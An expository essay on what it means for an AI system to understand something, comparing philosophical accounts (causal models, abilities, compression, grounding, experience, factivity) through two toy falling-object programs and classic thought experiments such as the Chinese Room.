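# What it means for an AI system to understand, and whether that idea can guide its design

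## The question and the terms needed to ask it

Machine understanding is a topic on the border of philosophy, cognitive science and computer science. It concerns what it would take for an artificial system to understand something, such as a language, a physical process or a task, and how anyone could find out that it did. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) often claim or deny that their systems understand, but they have no agreed account of what the word implies. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) use two very simple programs to illustrate the problem.

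Both programs take a time in seconds as input and return the distance that an object falls in that time. LOOK-UP reads the answer from a table of measured drops and gets 83% of the questions on a test right. EQUATION uses no stored measurements of drops and computes d = ½gt², where d is the distance, t the time and g the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared near the ground. The formula follows from Newton's laws but ignores air resistance, and EQUATION gets only 76% right on the same test.

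Suppose the air slows a light ball noticeably, so that it falls 18.3 metres in 2 seconds and 27.7 metres in 2.5 seconds. LOOK-UP has an entry for 2 seconds and correctly returns 18.3. EQUATION computes ½ × 9.8 × 2² = 19.6, which is more than a metre too far. For 2.5 seconds the table has no entry, so LOOK-UP returns nothing. EQUATION computes ½ × 9.8 × 2.5² = 30.6, which is about a tenth too far for the light ball but close to right for a steel one. EQUATION can also compute an answer for any other time, such as 2.6 or 2.61 seconds. A tester who picked more times from outside the table would lower LOOK-UP's score and could easily reverse the ranking.

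Chen and colleagues introduce two scientists, Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode, who accept all of these facts. Dr Benchmark holds that LOOK-UP understands falling objects more deeply, while Dr Decode holds that EQUATION does. More test drops would not resolve their disagreement, because neither is mistaken about how the programs behave. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds the same pattern in the wider debate, where people who disagree about whether current systems understand often differ over what understanding requires, and less often over what the systems do.

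### What understanding is and what only indicates it

The two scientists disagree about whether good performance *constitutes* understanding or is merely *evidence for* it. If it constitutes understanding, then understanding consists, at least in part, in performing well, and Dr Benchmark can judge it directly from the scores. Dr Decode treats a score as a sign of something inside the program, and in this case anyone can inspect the program to check. EQUATION contains the rule by which distance depends on time, while in LOOK-UP that rule is at best implicit in a list of numbers.

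The distinction seldom causes trouble with people, because the usual evidence of understanding is good. Chen and colleagues use the example of the bar exam, which American law graduates sit to get a licence to practise. A high mark normally goes with knowledge of the law, some relevant experience and an ability to handle new cases, so it is a fair sign of legal understanding, though few would claim that passing the exam is the same thing as understanding the law. GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, scored in the top tenth, according to the figure they cite. But it had no experience of legal practice, and the exam may not measure the ability to generalise in a machine as it does in a graduate. Anyone who infers legal understanding from GPT-4's mark therefore needs a separate reason to think that the mark is also evidence of understanding in a machine.

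Dr Decode finds a *model* in EQUATION, meaning an internal structure whose parts relate to one another as the parts of the thing understood do. Doubling t in the formula quadruples d, as it does for a body falling in a vacuum. (In "language model", the word instead refers to the whole trained program.) LOOK-UP's table is also a model on a generous reading, because it pairs longer times with longer distances. But it doesn't explicitly represent the *dependence relation*, the fact that one quantity changes because another does.

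Dr Benchmark, who cares only about performance, can prefer EQUATION too, though not for Dr Decode's reason. *Generalisation* is correct performance on cases beyond those that a system has stored or learned from, and EQUATION does better than LOOK-UP on a test of it, such as an unlisted drop where the air hardly matters. Researchers usually test generalisation on data held back from training, which tends to resemble the training data. *Out-of-distribution generalisation* is a stricter standard, which requires correct performance on cases unlike the training data, such as a drop on the Moon for a system trained only on drops on Earth.

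Real networks can go from memorising answers to computing them. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 + 5 makes 2. At first the network seemed only to have memorised the sums in its training data. A researcher left it training over a vacation and came back to find that its accuracy on unseen sums had risen sharply. The network had replaced the memorised answers with a compact procedure that represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds the angles. A test on the training sums alone would have missed the change, because the network got those right both before and after it.

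### Which system, and what target

Part of the confusion comes from questions that don't specify who or what is supposed to understand, or what they are supposed to understand. Chen and colleagues propose phrasing every such question as "Does S understand T?", where S is a system and T is the *target of understanding*. They sort systems into four levels, each with a human counterpart. Their examples draw on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues.

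| Level | What S refers to | A question about AI | A parallel question about people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base system | A technique or architecture as such, before anyone has trained an instance of it | Do LLMs understand language? | Do human beings, as a species, understand language? |
| Trained system | A particular system after training, frozen as it stands | Does GPT-3.5 understand English? | Do graduates of a particular language institute understand English? |
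| Embedded system | A trained system with access to outside resources while it runs | Does GPT-4 understand logic problems with the help of a person's step-by-step prompts? | Do graduates with pencil and paper understand first-order logic? |
| Distributed system | Trained systems and resources taken together as one unit | Do GPT-4 and the person prompting it, as a unit, understand logic problems? | Does the scientific community understand consciousness? |

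Evidence about a system at one level does not always support a conclusion at another. One trained network's failure at arithmetic does not show that networks of its kind cannot learn it. An embedded system can also have the same parts as a distributed one and differ only in which of them is credited with the result. Suppose that LOOK-UP has an operator who knows that distance grows with the square of time. Asked for the light ball's distance at 2.5 seconds, she multiplies the table's 18.3 metres for 2 seconds by (2.5 ÷ 2)² and gets 28.6 metres, which is nearer to the true 27.7 than EQUATION's 30.6. Operator and table together beat EQUATION on a question that the table alone could not answer, but it would be odd to conclude that the table had understood anything. The same difficulty is harder to see in commercial AI products, where what looks like a single system may pass each query to one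 of several trained models or tools.

The target of understanding, meaning the thing understood, must be specified just as carefully. *A theory of understanding for artificial intelligence* (2024) seeks a theory that covers both "Alice understands Newtonian mechanics" and "An LLM understands black holes". It notes that many philosophers consider only the understanding of single propositions, whereas people who ask about AI mostly want to know about whole subject areas. Subject areas have vague boundaries. If EQUATION does well on drops in a vacuum, should we credit it with some understanding of falling objects in general, or only of compact objects falling where there is no air? For language models, Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, separates two targets that are often conflated in debates, human language and the world it describes. A system might understand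 language without understanding much of the world, and the two kinds of understanding require different evidence.

Understanding also comes in degrees, which a yes-or-no question tends to hide. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* points out that people choose whom to ask for advice by who understands a subject better. They also credit experts with understanding despite some false beliefs. The philosopher Catherine Elgin gives the example of Copernicus, who had the Earth moving round the Sun in a circle, and Kepler, who made the orbit an ellipse. Each understood the planets better than his predecessors, although Copernicus's central claim was strictly false. EQUATION's neglect of the air is an idealisation, and the philosopher Linda Zagzebski has argued that such a simplification can give people more understanding for most purposes than the far more complicated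 truth would. Freeborn offers a scale meant to fit machines as well as people. A system that merely memorises its training data has no understanding. A system has a great deal of understanding if its compact internal model captures how the target's parts depend on one another and predicts well over a wide range of conditions. He holds that most real systems lie somewhere between.

### Knowing, predicting and succeeding

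A student who has memorised facts from a textbook may know a lot and understand little. Even knowing the cause of something can fall short of understanding it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes an example from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, in which someone learns from a reliable source that the Moon's gravity makes the tides rise and fall. She now knows why the tides move, but we would still expect her to ask how the Moon's pull moves them, because she doesn't grasp how the cause and effect are connected. A car mechanic who understands engines does grasp such connections, so he can make sense of an unfamiliar engine and anticipate how a change in one part will affect the others. Some philosophers do count understanding as a kind of knowledge, namely knowledge of causes or other dependence relations, and they would presumably say that the student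 has memorised the wrong kind of facts.

Feeling that you understand something does not mean that you do. According to the psychologist Frank Keil, people often think they understand how a helicopter gets its lift, or how the pedals drive a bicycle, when they are very wrong.

Predicting something is also different from understanding it. LOOK-UP predicts the two-second drop better than EQUATION does, but its table has no row for how far the ball would have fallen if gravity had been as weak as it is on the Moon. EQUATION's formula contains gravity as a separate term, so a user can set g to 1.6 and get ½ × 1.6 × 2² = 3.2 metres. Questions about how the target would have behaved if some part of it had been different are *what-if questions*, and many philosophers regard the ability to answer them as a mark of understanding.

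A household thermostat succeeds at its task. Engineers call it a *controller*, or regulator, meaning a device or program that acts on another system, the *plant*, to keep some quantity near a desired value. Here the plant is a heated room and the quantity is its temperature. An opened window is a *disturbance*, an outside influence that pushes the temperature away from the desired value. The thermostat can cope with the window by turning the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21, but hardly anyone would say that it understands heat. Whether harder control tasks require a controller to contain a model of its plant is partly a mathematical question, and the answer depends heavily on the assumptions.

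### From describing understanding to building it

The answer matters most directly to people deciding whether to deploy a system or act on its output. Queloz and Beckmann imagine a doctor whose AI system proposes a surprising diagnosis. A score of 95% on a diagnostic benchmark doesn't settle whether she should trust it, because a system can score well by using shortcuts and superficial cues. Its record on similar patients would help more, but which patients count as similar depends on what is wrong with this one, which is what she is trying to find out. She therefore needs some view of how the system reached its answer, and they argue that any view detailed enough to help her amounts to a judgement about understanding, whatever she calls it. The argument has less force for routine work, where a hospital can check a large sample of past answers against known outcomes. Builders, as Freeborn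 notes, can put their effort into larger networks and more data, or into giving a system explicit representations of causes. Dr Benchmark would choose whatever raised the score, while Dr Decode would want the law of falling bodies in the program even if the score dropped by seven points.

A *descriptive account* of understanding describes what people mean when they say a system understands, or what is true of the system when they say so. One example is Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks's account of scientific understanding, because they want it to reflect how scientists actually work. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) takes up their account.

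A *prescriptive theory* of understanding is precise enough for an engineer to use it to decide what to build, measure or change in a system. For example, an engineer asked to make LOOK-UP understand falling objects would know from the theory what to change and which test would show that the change had worked.

For the concept of understanding to guide design, someone has to *operationalise* it, that is, tie it to procedures that measure or produce it. Freeborn thinks that machine-learning researchers have been doing this piecemeal while avoiding the word "understanding". He suggests that when they argue over whether a network generalises or merely memorises, they are often arguing about understanding, with generalisation as a stand-in they know how to measure.

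## What philosophers say understanding consists of

Most philosophers who write about understanding start from the everyday idea that to understand something is to see how its parts fit together. They disagree about what this "seeing" is. Chen and colleagues sort the answers into two core accounts and two optional additions. The core accounts are the *model-based account*, on which understanding consists in having the right internal structure, and the *ability-based account*, on which it consists in being able to do the right range of things. Some philosophers also require the structure or ability to have the right causal history, and some require a certain kind of conscious experience. Nearly all of these philosophers were thinking about people, so applying their accounts to LOOK-UP and EQUATION, the table and the formula for falling objects, takes some interpretation.

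### Having the right model

A tradition going back to Aristotle holds that understanding why something happened is knowing what caused it. If your coffee has spilled and you learn that someone's knee jostled the table, you understand why it spilled. But people can know a cause and understand little, as Pritchard's example of the tides showed. In *Understanding as knowledge of causes*, Grimm (2014) defends a version of the traditional view, arguing that a person must primarily grasp the causal relationship in the world rather than a proposition about it.

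Grimm uses causal maps, diagrams with arrows from causes to effects, to explain what grasping a relationship involves. A map for a falling ball would have arrows from the strength of gravity, the time in the air and air resistance to the distance fallen. The map doesn't specify the values of these quantities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Grimm calls such maps "mobile" because anyone who takes one in properly can anticipate whether and how a change in one value would alter the others.

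Michael Strevens, another philosopher of science, thinks that people grasp causes through deductive arguments. The law of falling bodies, with a gravitational acceleration of 9.8 metres per second squared, implies that a dropped ball falls 19.6 metres in 2 seconds. The premises make the conclusion true in something like the way that gravity makes the ball fall, and a person grasps the cause by seeing why the conclusion must follow. Not every valid deduction mirrors a cause. We can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the Sun, but the shadow doesn't cause the pole's height.

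Kareem Khalifa thinks that understanding is knowledge of an explanation and requires no special mental act. On his view, scientists get this knowledge in the ordinary way, by testing rival explanations and discarding the bad ones. He grants that this takes abilities but calls them "especially unspecial".

EQUATION does better than LOOK-UP on all three views, because it contains the dependence relation that Dr Decode cares about. But its formula, unlike a causal map, doesn't show which quantities affect which. A user can rearrange d = ½gt² into g = 2d/t² and calculate gravity from the distance, although making a ball fall farther, say by thinning the air, would not strengthen gravity. EQUATION does compute in the causal direction, since it takes in a time and returns a distance, but nothing in the program marks that direction as causal. Grimm and Strevens would presumably want more than the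 formula. Khalifa's view has a different problem, because philosophers usually take knowledge to involve belief, and whether any AI system has beliefs is controversial. Chen and colleagues suggest requiring only a representation with the same causal or explanatory content instead of a belief.

A model can also go unused. The philosopher John Greco distinguishes the object of understanding from its vehicle. A tourist who studies a map of Manhattan comes to understand the streets. The map is only the vehicle, and it understands nothing while it lies in a drawer. Similarly, Chen and colleagues argue that if researchers found Newton's law of gravitation encoded in the brain of someone who constantly misapplied it, we would be reluctant to say that he understood gravitation.

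Defenders of model-based accounts can reply that the model has to guide what the system does. The cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul include this requirement in their definition of a *world model*, which must both preserve the structure of things in the world and be "behaviorally efficacious". The reply deals with the misapplied law, but it makes understanding depend partly on what the system can do, and Chen and colleagues ask whether it tacitly adopts an ability-based account.

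### Being able to do the right things

Ludwig Wittgenstein held that the meaning of a word is its use in a language. On a natural extension of his view, you understand the word "bottle" if you can use it appropriately in different contexts. He denied that this requires any particular representation in the head, so looking for understanding there would be a mistake.

For targets other than words, someone has to specify which abilities count. James Woodward picks the ability to answer what-if questions about what would happen if someone intervened. A falling barometer needle is a good sign of a coming storm, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't cause one. Someone who expects it to doesn't understand the weather, however good his forecasts have been. EQUATION can be used to answer such questions about changes in gravity, but it has no term for the air, so it can't be used to predict what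 would happen to the light ball if the air were thicker. LOOK-UP can't answer either kind of question, though an engineer could add tables of drops measured on the Moon and in thicker air. If understanding is simply the ability to answer, LOOK-UP would then understand more than before.

Alison Hills sets a more demanding standard for understanding why something is so. Take her example that it is right to give money to charity because we owe help to the very needy. Someone could accept this on another person's word with only a dim idea of how the two halves of the claim are connected. He would lack "cognitive control" over the connection, which Hills breaks down into six abilities. Someone who understands that p is true because of q can follow another person's explanation of why p is true, explain it in her own words, infer p when told q, and give q as the reason when told p. She can also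 do the last two in similar cases. EQUATION has at most two of the six abilities. It can calculate the distance from the time in familiar and new cases, but it can't take a fall of 19.6 metres and give the reason for it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Emily Sullivan's objection to Hills, which is that ordinary knowledge needs abilities too. To know that a traffic light is red, I must be someone who would have noticed if it had been green. If Sullivan is right, abilities alone don't separate understanding from knowledge. Hills could answer that the abilities on her list go well beyond tracking the colour of a light, but then the difference between understanding and knowledge seems to be one of degree.

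Henk de Regt arrived at his account through the history of physics. In the 1920s Erwin Schrödinger complained that Werner Heisenberg's version of quantum mechanics was unintelligible because it was abstract mathematics that nobody could picture. In a podcast interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 225 Henk De Regt* (2025), de Regt explains that he kept Schrödinger's concern with intelligibility but came to regard pictures as one tool for using a theory, helpful to some scientists and not to others. *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (de Regt and Dieks, 2003) turned this view into a general criterion, under which the same theory can be intelligible at one time and not at another.

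In the later version, from de Regt's 2017 book, a theory T is intelligible to scientists in a given context if "they can recognize the qualitatively characteristic consequences of T without performing exact calculations". Scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if they have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the observations and is consistent. A physicist looking at ½gt² can see without doing any arithmetic that a body in the air for twice as long falls about four times as far, and that everything falls more slowly on the Moon. EQUATION can only do exact calculations, so it lacks the skill de Regt describes, and LOOK-UP has no theory at all.

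EQUATION's failure is not quite conclusive, because de Regt gives only a sufficient condition for intelligibility, according to a review of *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. A theory might be intelligible in some other way. De Regt helped develop a benchmark that scores AI systems on their answers, but he told Brain Inspired that he still hesitates to call a good score real understanding. His account requires an intelligible theory, and he wrote it with human scientists in mind.

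The review's more serious objection is that a just-so story, an explanation made up after the event to fit the facts, can be intelligible, consistent and true to the observations without giving anyone any understanding. De Regt partly answers this by excluding intelligent design, for example, because nobody can use its principles to construct specific explanations that fit the evidence. But he accepts psychology and sociology, whose theoretical principles he describes as loose, and the reviewer doubts that they do much better on this test.

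Ability-based accounts can also be too generous. Stuart (2025), in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, compares people with perfect eyesight to people with slightly blurred eyesight. The first group can see more detail, but that doesn't mean they understand more, just as standing in an archive isn't the same as understanding history. A radiologist who can spot tumours in X-rays does seem to understand something. Stuart's explanation is that she has a skill she learned through deliberate practice, can control, and deserves credit for. He concludes that no current or near-future algorithm can have this kind of understanding. An engineer might reasonably ask why credit matters, since a self-driving car could presumably manage without it. Linda Zagzebski points out that we understand a stop sign with almost no effort, and Stuart allows that this may be a "deviant" sort of understanding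 that deserves no praise.

### The Chinese Room and Block's look-up machine

If understanding is just the ability to give the right answers, it shouldn't matter how a system arrives at them. John Searle attacked this idea in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Some researchers at the time had written programs that answered questions about short stories, such as one about a man who orders a hamburger, finds it burned and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, such a program could answer that he hadn't, although the story didn't say so. Searle's argument that the program doesn't understand the story goes like this:

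1. A man who reads English but no Chinese is alone in a room with a stock of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English.
2. People outside pass him a story in Chinese and some questions about it. He identifies the symbols purely by their shapes, follows the rules, and passes other symbols back.
3. The rules are so good that Chinese readers can't tell his answers from those of a native speaker.
4. He is doing everything that a computer does when it runs such a program, but he doesn't understand a word of the story.
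5. So running a program is not enough for understanding, whether a man runs it or a computer does.

The usual answer is the *systems reply*, which objects to the last step. The man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the symbols and his notes. Nobody expects a single part of the brain to understand English, so the man's ignorance of Chinese is little evidence about the whole system, which may well understand it.

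Searle responded by imagining that the man memorises the rule book and does all the work in his head. He no longer needs the room, because the whole system is now inside him. He still doesn't understand Chinese, so Searle concludes that the system doesn't either.

Defenders of the systems reply can say that the man now has two systems in one head, much as one computer can run two programs with no access to each other's data. When he sincerely says in English that he knows no Chinese, he is reporting on only one of them. Searle found this absurd, because the part of the man that speaks English knows that "hamburger" stands for hamburgers, while the other part has only rules about which squiggle follows which. He thought that saying the second part understands assumes what his opponents have to prove. But Searle's own case rests on what the man can report, and his opponents reject that evidence.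 I don't see how either side could persuade the other without an independent account of what it takes for a symbol to mean something.

Searle meant the argument to cover every possible program, so it counts against EQUATION as much as against LOOK-UP. In his 1984 lectures, which de Regt described on the Brain Inspired podcast, Searle expected great advances in computing but thought that none of them would get a computer from manipulating symbols to grasping their meaning.

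In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a typed conversation of limited length, say an hour. Its programmers have stored every sensible conversation that fits in that time. Each time a judge types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and returns the next line. It could pass as a person for the full hour, yet Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster. He concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers. Unlike Searle, he left open the possibility that a better kind of program might be intelligent.

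Nobody could build Block's machine. If a judge had only ten sensible things to say at each of 100 turns, the machine would need replies for 10¹⁰⁰ conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block replied that his point was about the concept of intelligence, so the machine only has to be possible in principle. That seems a good reply to someone who says that performance constitutes understanding. But the size of the table matters when we judge a real machine, because a system that converses this well and fits inside a building must have some more compact way of producing its answers. Its performance is therefore evidence about how it works internally.

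### Understanding as compression

Wilkenfeld argues in *Understanding as Compression* that to understand something is to have a compact model of it and the ability to work out the details from that model. He remembers a fellow graduate student who prepared for a logic exam by memorising an entire proof. If the student had forgotten even one trivial step, he would have been lost. An experienced logician instead remembers the proof's main idea and the rules of the system, and works out the rest when she needs it. On Wilkenfeld's account, one person understands a thing better than another if she can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate description.

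To measure compression, Wilkenfeld borrows a simple version of the *minimum description length* principle from statistics. The total length of a description is

L(M) + L(D|M)

where L(M) is the number of bits needed to state a general rule M, and L(D|M) is the number needed to state the data D for someone who already has the rule. The following numbers are invented. Suppose that LOOK-UP stores 1,000 measured drops at 20 bits each. EQUATION's formula takes 200 bits, but it ignores the air, so recovering the measurements also requires a correction for each drop. For the light ball at 2 seconds, the formula gives 19.6 metres and the correction is −1.3. Suppose that each correction takes 5 bits.

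| Description | Rule | Data, given the rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table alone | none | 1,000 × 20 = 20,000 bits | 20,000 bits |
| Formula with corrections | 200 bits | 1,000 × 5 = 5,000 bits | 5,200 bits |

The formula with corrections reproduces the whole table in about a quarter of the space, and also gives distances for times that nobody has measured. It can do this only because the drops follow a pattern. If the distances were random, the corrections would be as long as the entries themselves and the formula's 200 bits would be wasted. With only ten drops, the table takes 200 bits and the formula with corrections takes 250, so memorising the table takes less space. From the fourteenth drop onwards, the formula with corrections is shorter.

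Adding terms to a formula makes the corrections shorter but the rule longer. This trade-off discourages *overfitting*, in which a rule follows accidental measurement errors. Wilkenfeld discusses 22 data points that lie roughly on a simple curve. A far more complicated curve would fit them better but would predict new points badly. He accepts the awkward consequence that the complicated curve gives more understanding to someone who cares only about those 22 points. The simple curve is better for anyone interested in the wider world.

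One objection is that understanding often makes things more complicated. Physicists understand gravity better because they related it to the curvature of space-time, which is hardly simpler than Newton's law. Wilkenfeld answers that whatever a person understands has to fit in her head. She can't hold every detail of a complicated theory, so she must be holding something simpler from which she can recover the details she needs.

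A computer can also compress something without understanding it. For example, it can shorten a proof by exploiting repeated strings of symbols, as a zip program does. Wilkenfeld replies that his account is about people, who would hardly ever compress a proof that way, and that the kinds of compression people find useful tend to bring understanding. This may be a good defence of the account for people, but it doesn't work for machines, which do use such methods. His answer about complexity also depends on human limits of memory, which machines don't share. *Compressing Graphs* proposes a model called *Compressible Graph Maximalism*, which adds structure to the account by treating what a person understands as a compressible network of connections, much like Grimm's maps.

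### The right causal history

One reply to Searle was to put the computer in a robot with cameras and arms, so that its symbols would be connected to real hamburgers. Searle answered that the man in the room would just receive more symbols, some of them from a camera. Many people still think such connections matter. *Grounding* is the term for how symbols get their meaning from something other than more symbols.

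Causal history can determine what a system's understanding is about. Chen and colleagues describe an image classifier that labels a picture "class 949". The label is about strawberries because the training pictures showed strawberries and the people who labelled them had strawberries in mind. In another example, an AI therapist has learned about a patient called Alex over many sessions. A second Alex, whom it has never met, is so similar that sessions with her would have left the system in exactly the same state. If we think the system understands only the first Alex, its present structure and behaviour can't be the reason.

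Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that no system can learn meaning from text alone. They imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands or anything on them, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict how one islander will reply to the other. Eventually it cuts the cable and takes that islander's place. It handles small talk easily, and when the other islander describes a coconut catapult she has built, it can reply that this is a great idea. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

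Some replies point out that the octopus had only heard two people chatting, whereas a language model trains on a vast amount of text, including plenty about bears, and current models can give sensible advice about them. Bender and Koller can answer that the reader supplies the advice's meaning, as the islander did with the praise for her catapult. The bear example is therefore a poor test of their view, which doesn't really depend on whether the octopus can give good advice about the bear.

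Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen reply more directly in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). We can refer to Napoleon without having met him because we got his name from people who got it from other people, in a chain that leads back to him. A language model's words come from the same community of speakers, so they may refer to Napoleon in the same way. Critics such as Bender and Koller object that joining the chain takes an intention to communicate, which they think language models lack. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), question whether reference is so important. They argue that much of a word's meaning lies in how the concept behind it relates to other concepts, and that a system could learn a lot about those relations from text. On this view, the dispute about the octopus is partly about which internal structure it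 has acquired.

Philosophers also disagree about whether someone can come to understand something by luck. Jonathan Kvanvig imagines a reader whose history book about the Comanche is full of errors, but whose dyslexia happens to turn them all into truths. Kvanvig thinks this reader could still come to understand the subject. In *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, Grimm (2006) argues instead that luck can undermine understanding just as it undermines knowledge. Duncan Pritchard's view is in between. He thinks you could understand why your house burned down if you happened to ask the one honest person in a town full of liars, but not if you asked a liar whose story happened to be true.

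If history matters, LOOK-UP does fairly well because its entries are measurements of real drops, although a table of measurements hardly justifies crediting it with understanding gravity. EQUATION has an indirect connection to real falling bodies if someone who knew Newton's laws typed in its formula, but none if a random generator produced it. Grimm and Kvanvig would probably disagree about whether that lack of connection matters. An engineer who had tested the formula thoroughly might not care where it came from.

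### Conscious experience

The philosopher Stephen Turner argues that some understanding depends on having had certain experiences. His example, which Chen and colleagues quote, is a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is, even though the daughter knows the word. Understanding another person's grief may also depend on experience. Even in science, imagining something can seem to add to what we understand from the facts. Many people know that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth, but picturing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn makes the difference easier to understand.

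De Regt argues that the feeling of understanding, which Keil found unreliable, is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. This doesn't answer Turner's example, which is about experiencing love, not about feeling that you understand it. Chen and colleagues respond differently, suggesting that experience may cause understanding without being part of it. Perhaps a person must have been in love to form a good model of love, but the understanding lies entirely in the model. If so, a machine might conceivably acquire the model in another way.

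The requirement doesn't distinguish LOOK-UP from EQUATION, since presumably neither has experiences. It would also be very hard to apply to a more sophisticated system, because researchers have no widely accepted way to measure experience.

### Whether understanding has to be true

Physics teachers often ask students to imagine a block sliding down a frictionless plane. On a 30-degree slope, it accelerates at 9.8 × sin 30°, or 4.9 metres per second squared, whatever its mass. Real planes all have friction, and on a slippery one, where friction is 5% of the force pressing the block against the surface, the acceleration is about 4.5. The students have learned something false about real planes, but most teachers would say they now understand sliding blocks better.

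Philosophers who call understanding *factive* hold that it has to consist of truths. They can say that the students learned a truth along with the falsehood: with or without this kind of friction, a steeper slope makes the block accelerate faster and its mass makes no difference. The frictionless plane helped them see this but is not part of what they understand. Non-factivists reply that the idealisation itself often provides the explanation. Höhl's *Scientific Understanding* describes their position as the view that we gain understanding from idealisations, and that understanding does not always require truth.

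The dispute is about whether a false theory or model that helps scientists always contains a truth that explains just as much. Such a truth seems easy to find for the frictionless plane and much harder for some discarded theories. In the 18th century, chemists explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston, which doesn't exist. De Regt believes the theory gave them some understanding, though less than the oxygen theory that replaced it. In *Scientific understanding*, de Regt points to the many unrealistic and even fictional models through which scientists have reached understanding. A factivist could say that the phlogiston chemists had noticed real similarities between burning and rusting, and that their understanding went no further than that.

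EQUATION neglects the air much as the students neglect friction. If every stored statement had to be exactly true, LOOK-UP would rank above EQUATION. A factivist can avoid this by crediting EQUATION with a truth about falling in a vacuum, or about how distance approximately depends on time. Wilkenfeld keeps a requirement of accuracy in his account but says that he could drop it. His measure of compression also suggests when an idealisation is worth having. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a formula with a term for the air takes 300 bits and leaves corrections of only 1 bit per drop. For 20 drops it needs slightly more bits in total than the simpler formula with its 5-bit corrections, 320 against 300, but for 1,000 drops it needs far fewer, 1,300 against 5,200.

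An idealisation is a deliberate simplification, so it also differs from a mistake. On the Brain Inspired podcast, De Regt gave the example of a language model that correctly counts the letters in a word, then changes its answer when someone asks whether it is sure. He compared this to a scientist who makes a wrong prediction from a theory.

### What the accounts leave open for a builder

Suppose an engineer asks these philosophers how to make LOOK-UP understand falling objects. Grimm would tell her to give it a causal map. She would still have to decide whether the map needs a term for the air or the ball's shape, and how much error to accept. If she were training a neural network instead of writing a formula, she would also need to know what kind of training produces such a map and how to recognise it among the network's millions of numbers.

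Woodward would tell a designer to make her system answer what-if questions, but there are infinitely many of them, and she could satisfy any finite list by adding more lookup tables, which is how Block's machine works. De Regt's standard depends on the skills of the scientists using the theory, so she would have to find out who the users are before she could apply it.

Compression at least gives a designer a number to reduce. But the number depends on which data she includes, and for a small dataset it can also depend on the language she writes the rule in. Wilkenfeld counts only useful information, and what is useful depends on the context. If understanding requires a causal history, she would collect measurements of real drops but wouldn't know how many are enough. If it requires experience, she has no way to test for it.

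She would also have to choose between these aims when they conflict. If she replaced LOOK-UP's table with EQUATION's formula, the system could answer what-if questions but would score seven points lower on the test. None of the philosophers says how many points that ability is worth, and most never meant to, because they were trying to describe understanding in people. Kristinn Thórisson, an AI researcher, has written a definition for machines, but for most of the accounts that engineers might borrow, someone would still have to supply the target, the tolerances and the tests.

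## When an account of understanding can prescribe a design

An account of understanding can prescribe how people should use the word or what engineers should build. A rule about the word might, for instance, rule out the claim that LOOK-UP, the table of measured drops, understands gravity. Chen and colleagues make this distinction when they write that clarifying machine understanding has implications for how AI researchers should talk and also for "what they should do". A team could follow a rule about the word by removing it from all its papers, without changing any code.

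Hubert and Malfatti (2022), in *Towards Ideal Understanding*, also use the words "descriptive" and "prescriptive", but they apply them to scientific research rather than machine design. The two philosophers ask what it would take to understand a phenomenon as well as anyone conceivably could. In a footnote, they call this ideal descriptive because it partly captures what scientists do, and prescriptive because it sets norms for what scientists ought to do. The footnote also includes a warning that engineers could use, which is that omniscience would be a poor ideal because it would be "vacuously prescriptive". Scientists would always have to know more, but they would have no guidance on what to find out. Telling an engineer to make LOOK-UP "understand falling objects better" is vacuous in the same way unless the engineer is also told what to change.

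Some researchers go directly from describing how people understand to designing AI. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* adopts de Regt and Dieks's account and proposes to get a clear picture of how scientists gain understanding and then "instil it to artificial systems afterwards". But a skill that helps people may not help a machine. Physicists benefit from seeing roughly what a theory implies without working it out, partly because exact calculation is slow and tiring for them. EQUATION, the program that computes d = ½gt², calculates almost instantly, so it isn't obvious what it would gain from the same skill.

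### Replacing a loose concept with an exact one

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term *explication* for deliberately replacing a loose everyday concept with an exact one. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he gave four criteria for doing this well. Replacing "warm" with "temperature" illustrates them.

- **Similarity.** People can use the new concept in most of the cases where they used the old one. Things that feel warmer usually have a higher temperature, although a metal railing feels colder than a wooden one at the same temperature.
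- **Exactness.** Explicit rules fix how to apply the new concept. Two people with good thermometers will agree.
- **Fruitfulness.** The new concept allows many general statements, such as the laws that connect a gas's temperature with its pressure.
- **Simplicity.** The new concept is as simple as the other three criteria allow.

*Semantic Knowledge Technologies* (2026) similarly ties "understanding" to five tests. A machine understands a statement to the degree that it can *check* it against what the machine already holds, *connect* its terms to things already represented there, *derive* consequences from it by a traceable route, *act* on it by running the computations linked to its terms, and *delimit* it by reporting the limits of what the machine holds and refusing questions beyond them. Of the two falling-object programs, LOOK-UP surprisingly comes closer to passing the last test. Asked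 about the light ball at 2.5 seconds, EQUATION returns 30.6 metres without warning that it ignores air resistance. LOOK-UP has no entry for that time and returns nothing, which is at least a crude refusal.

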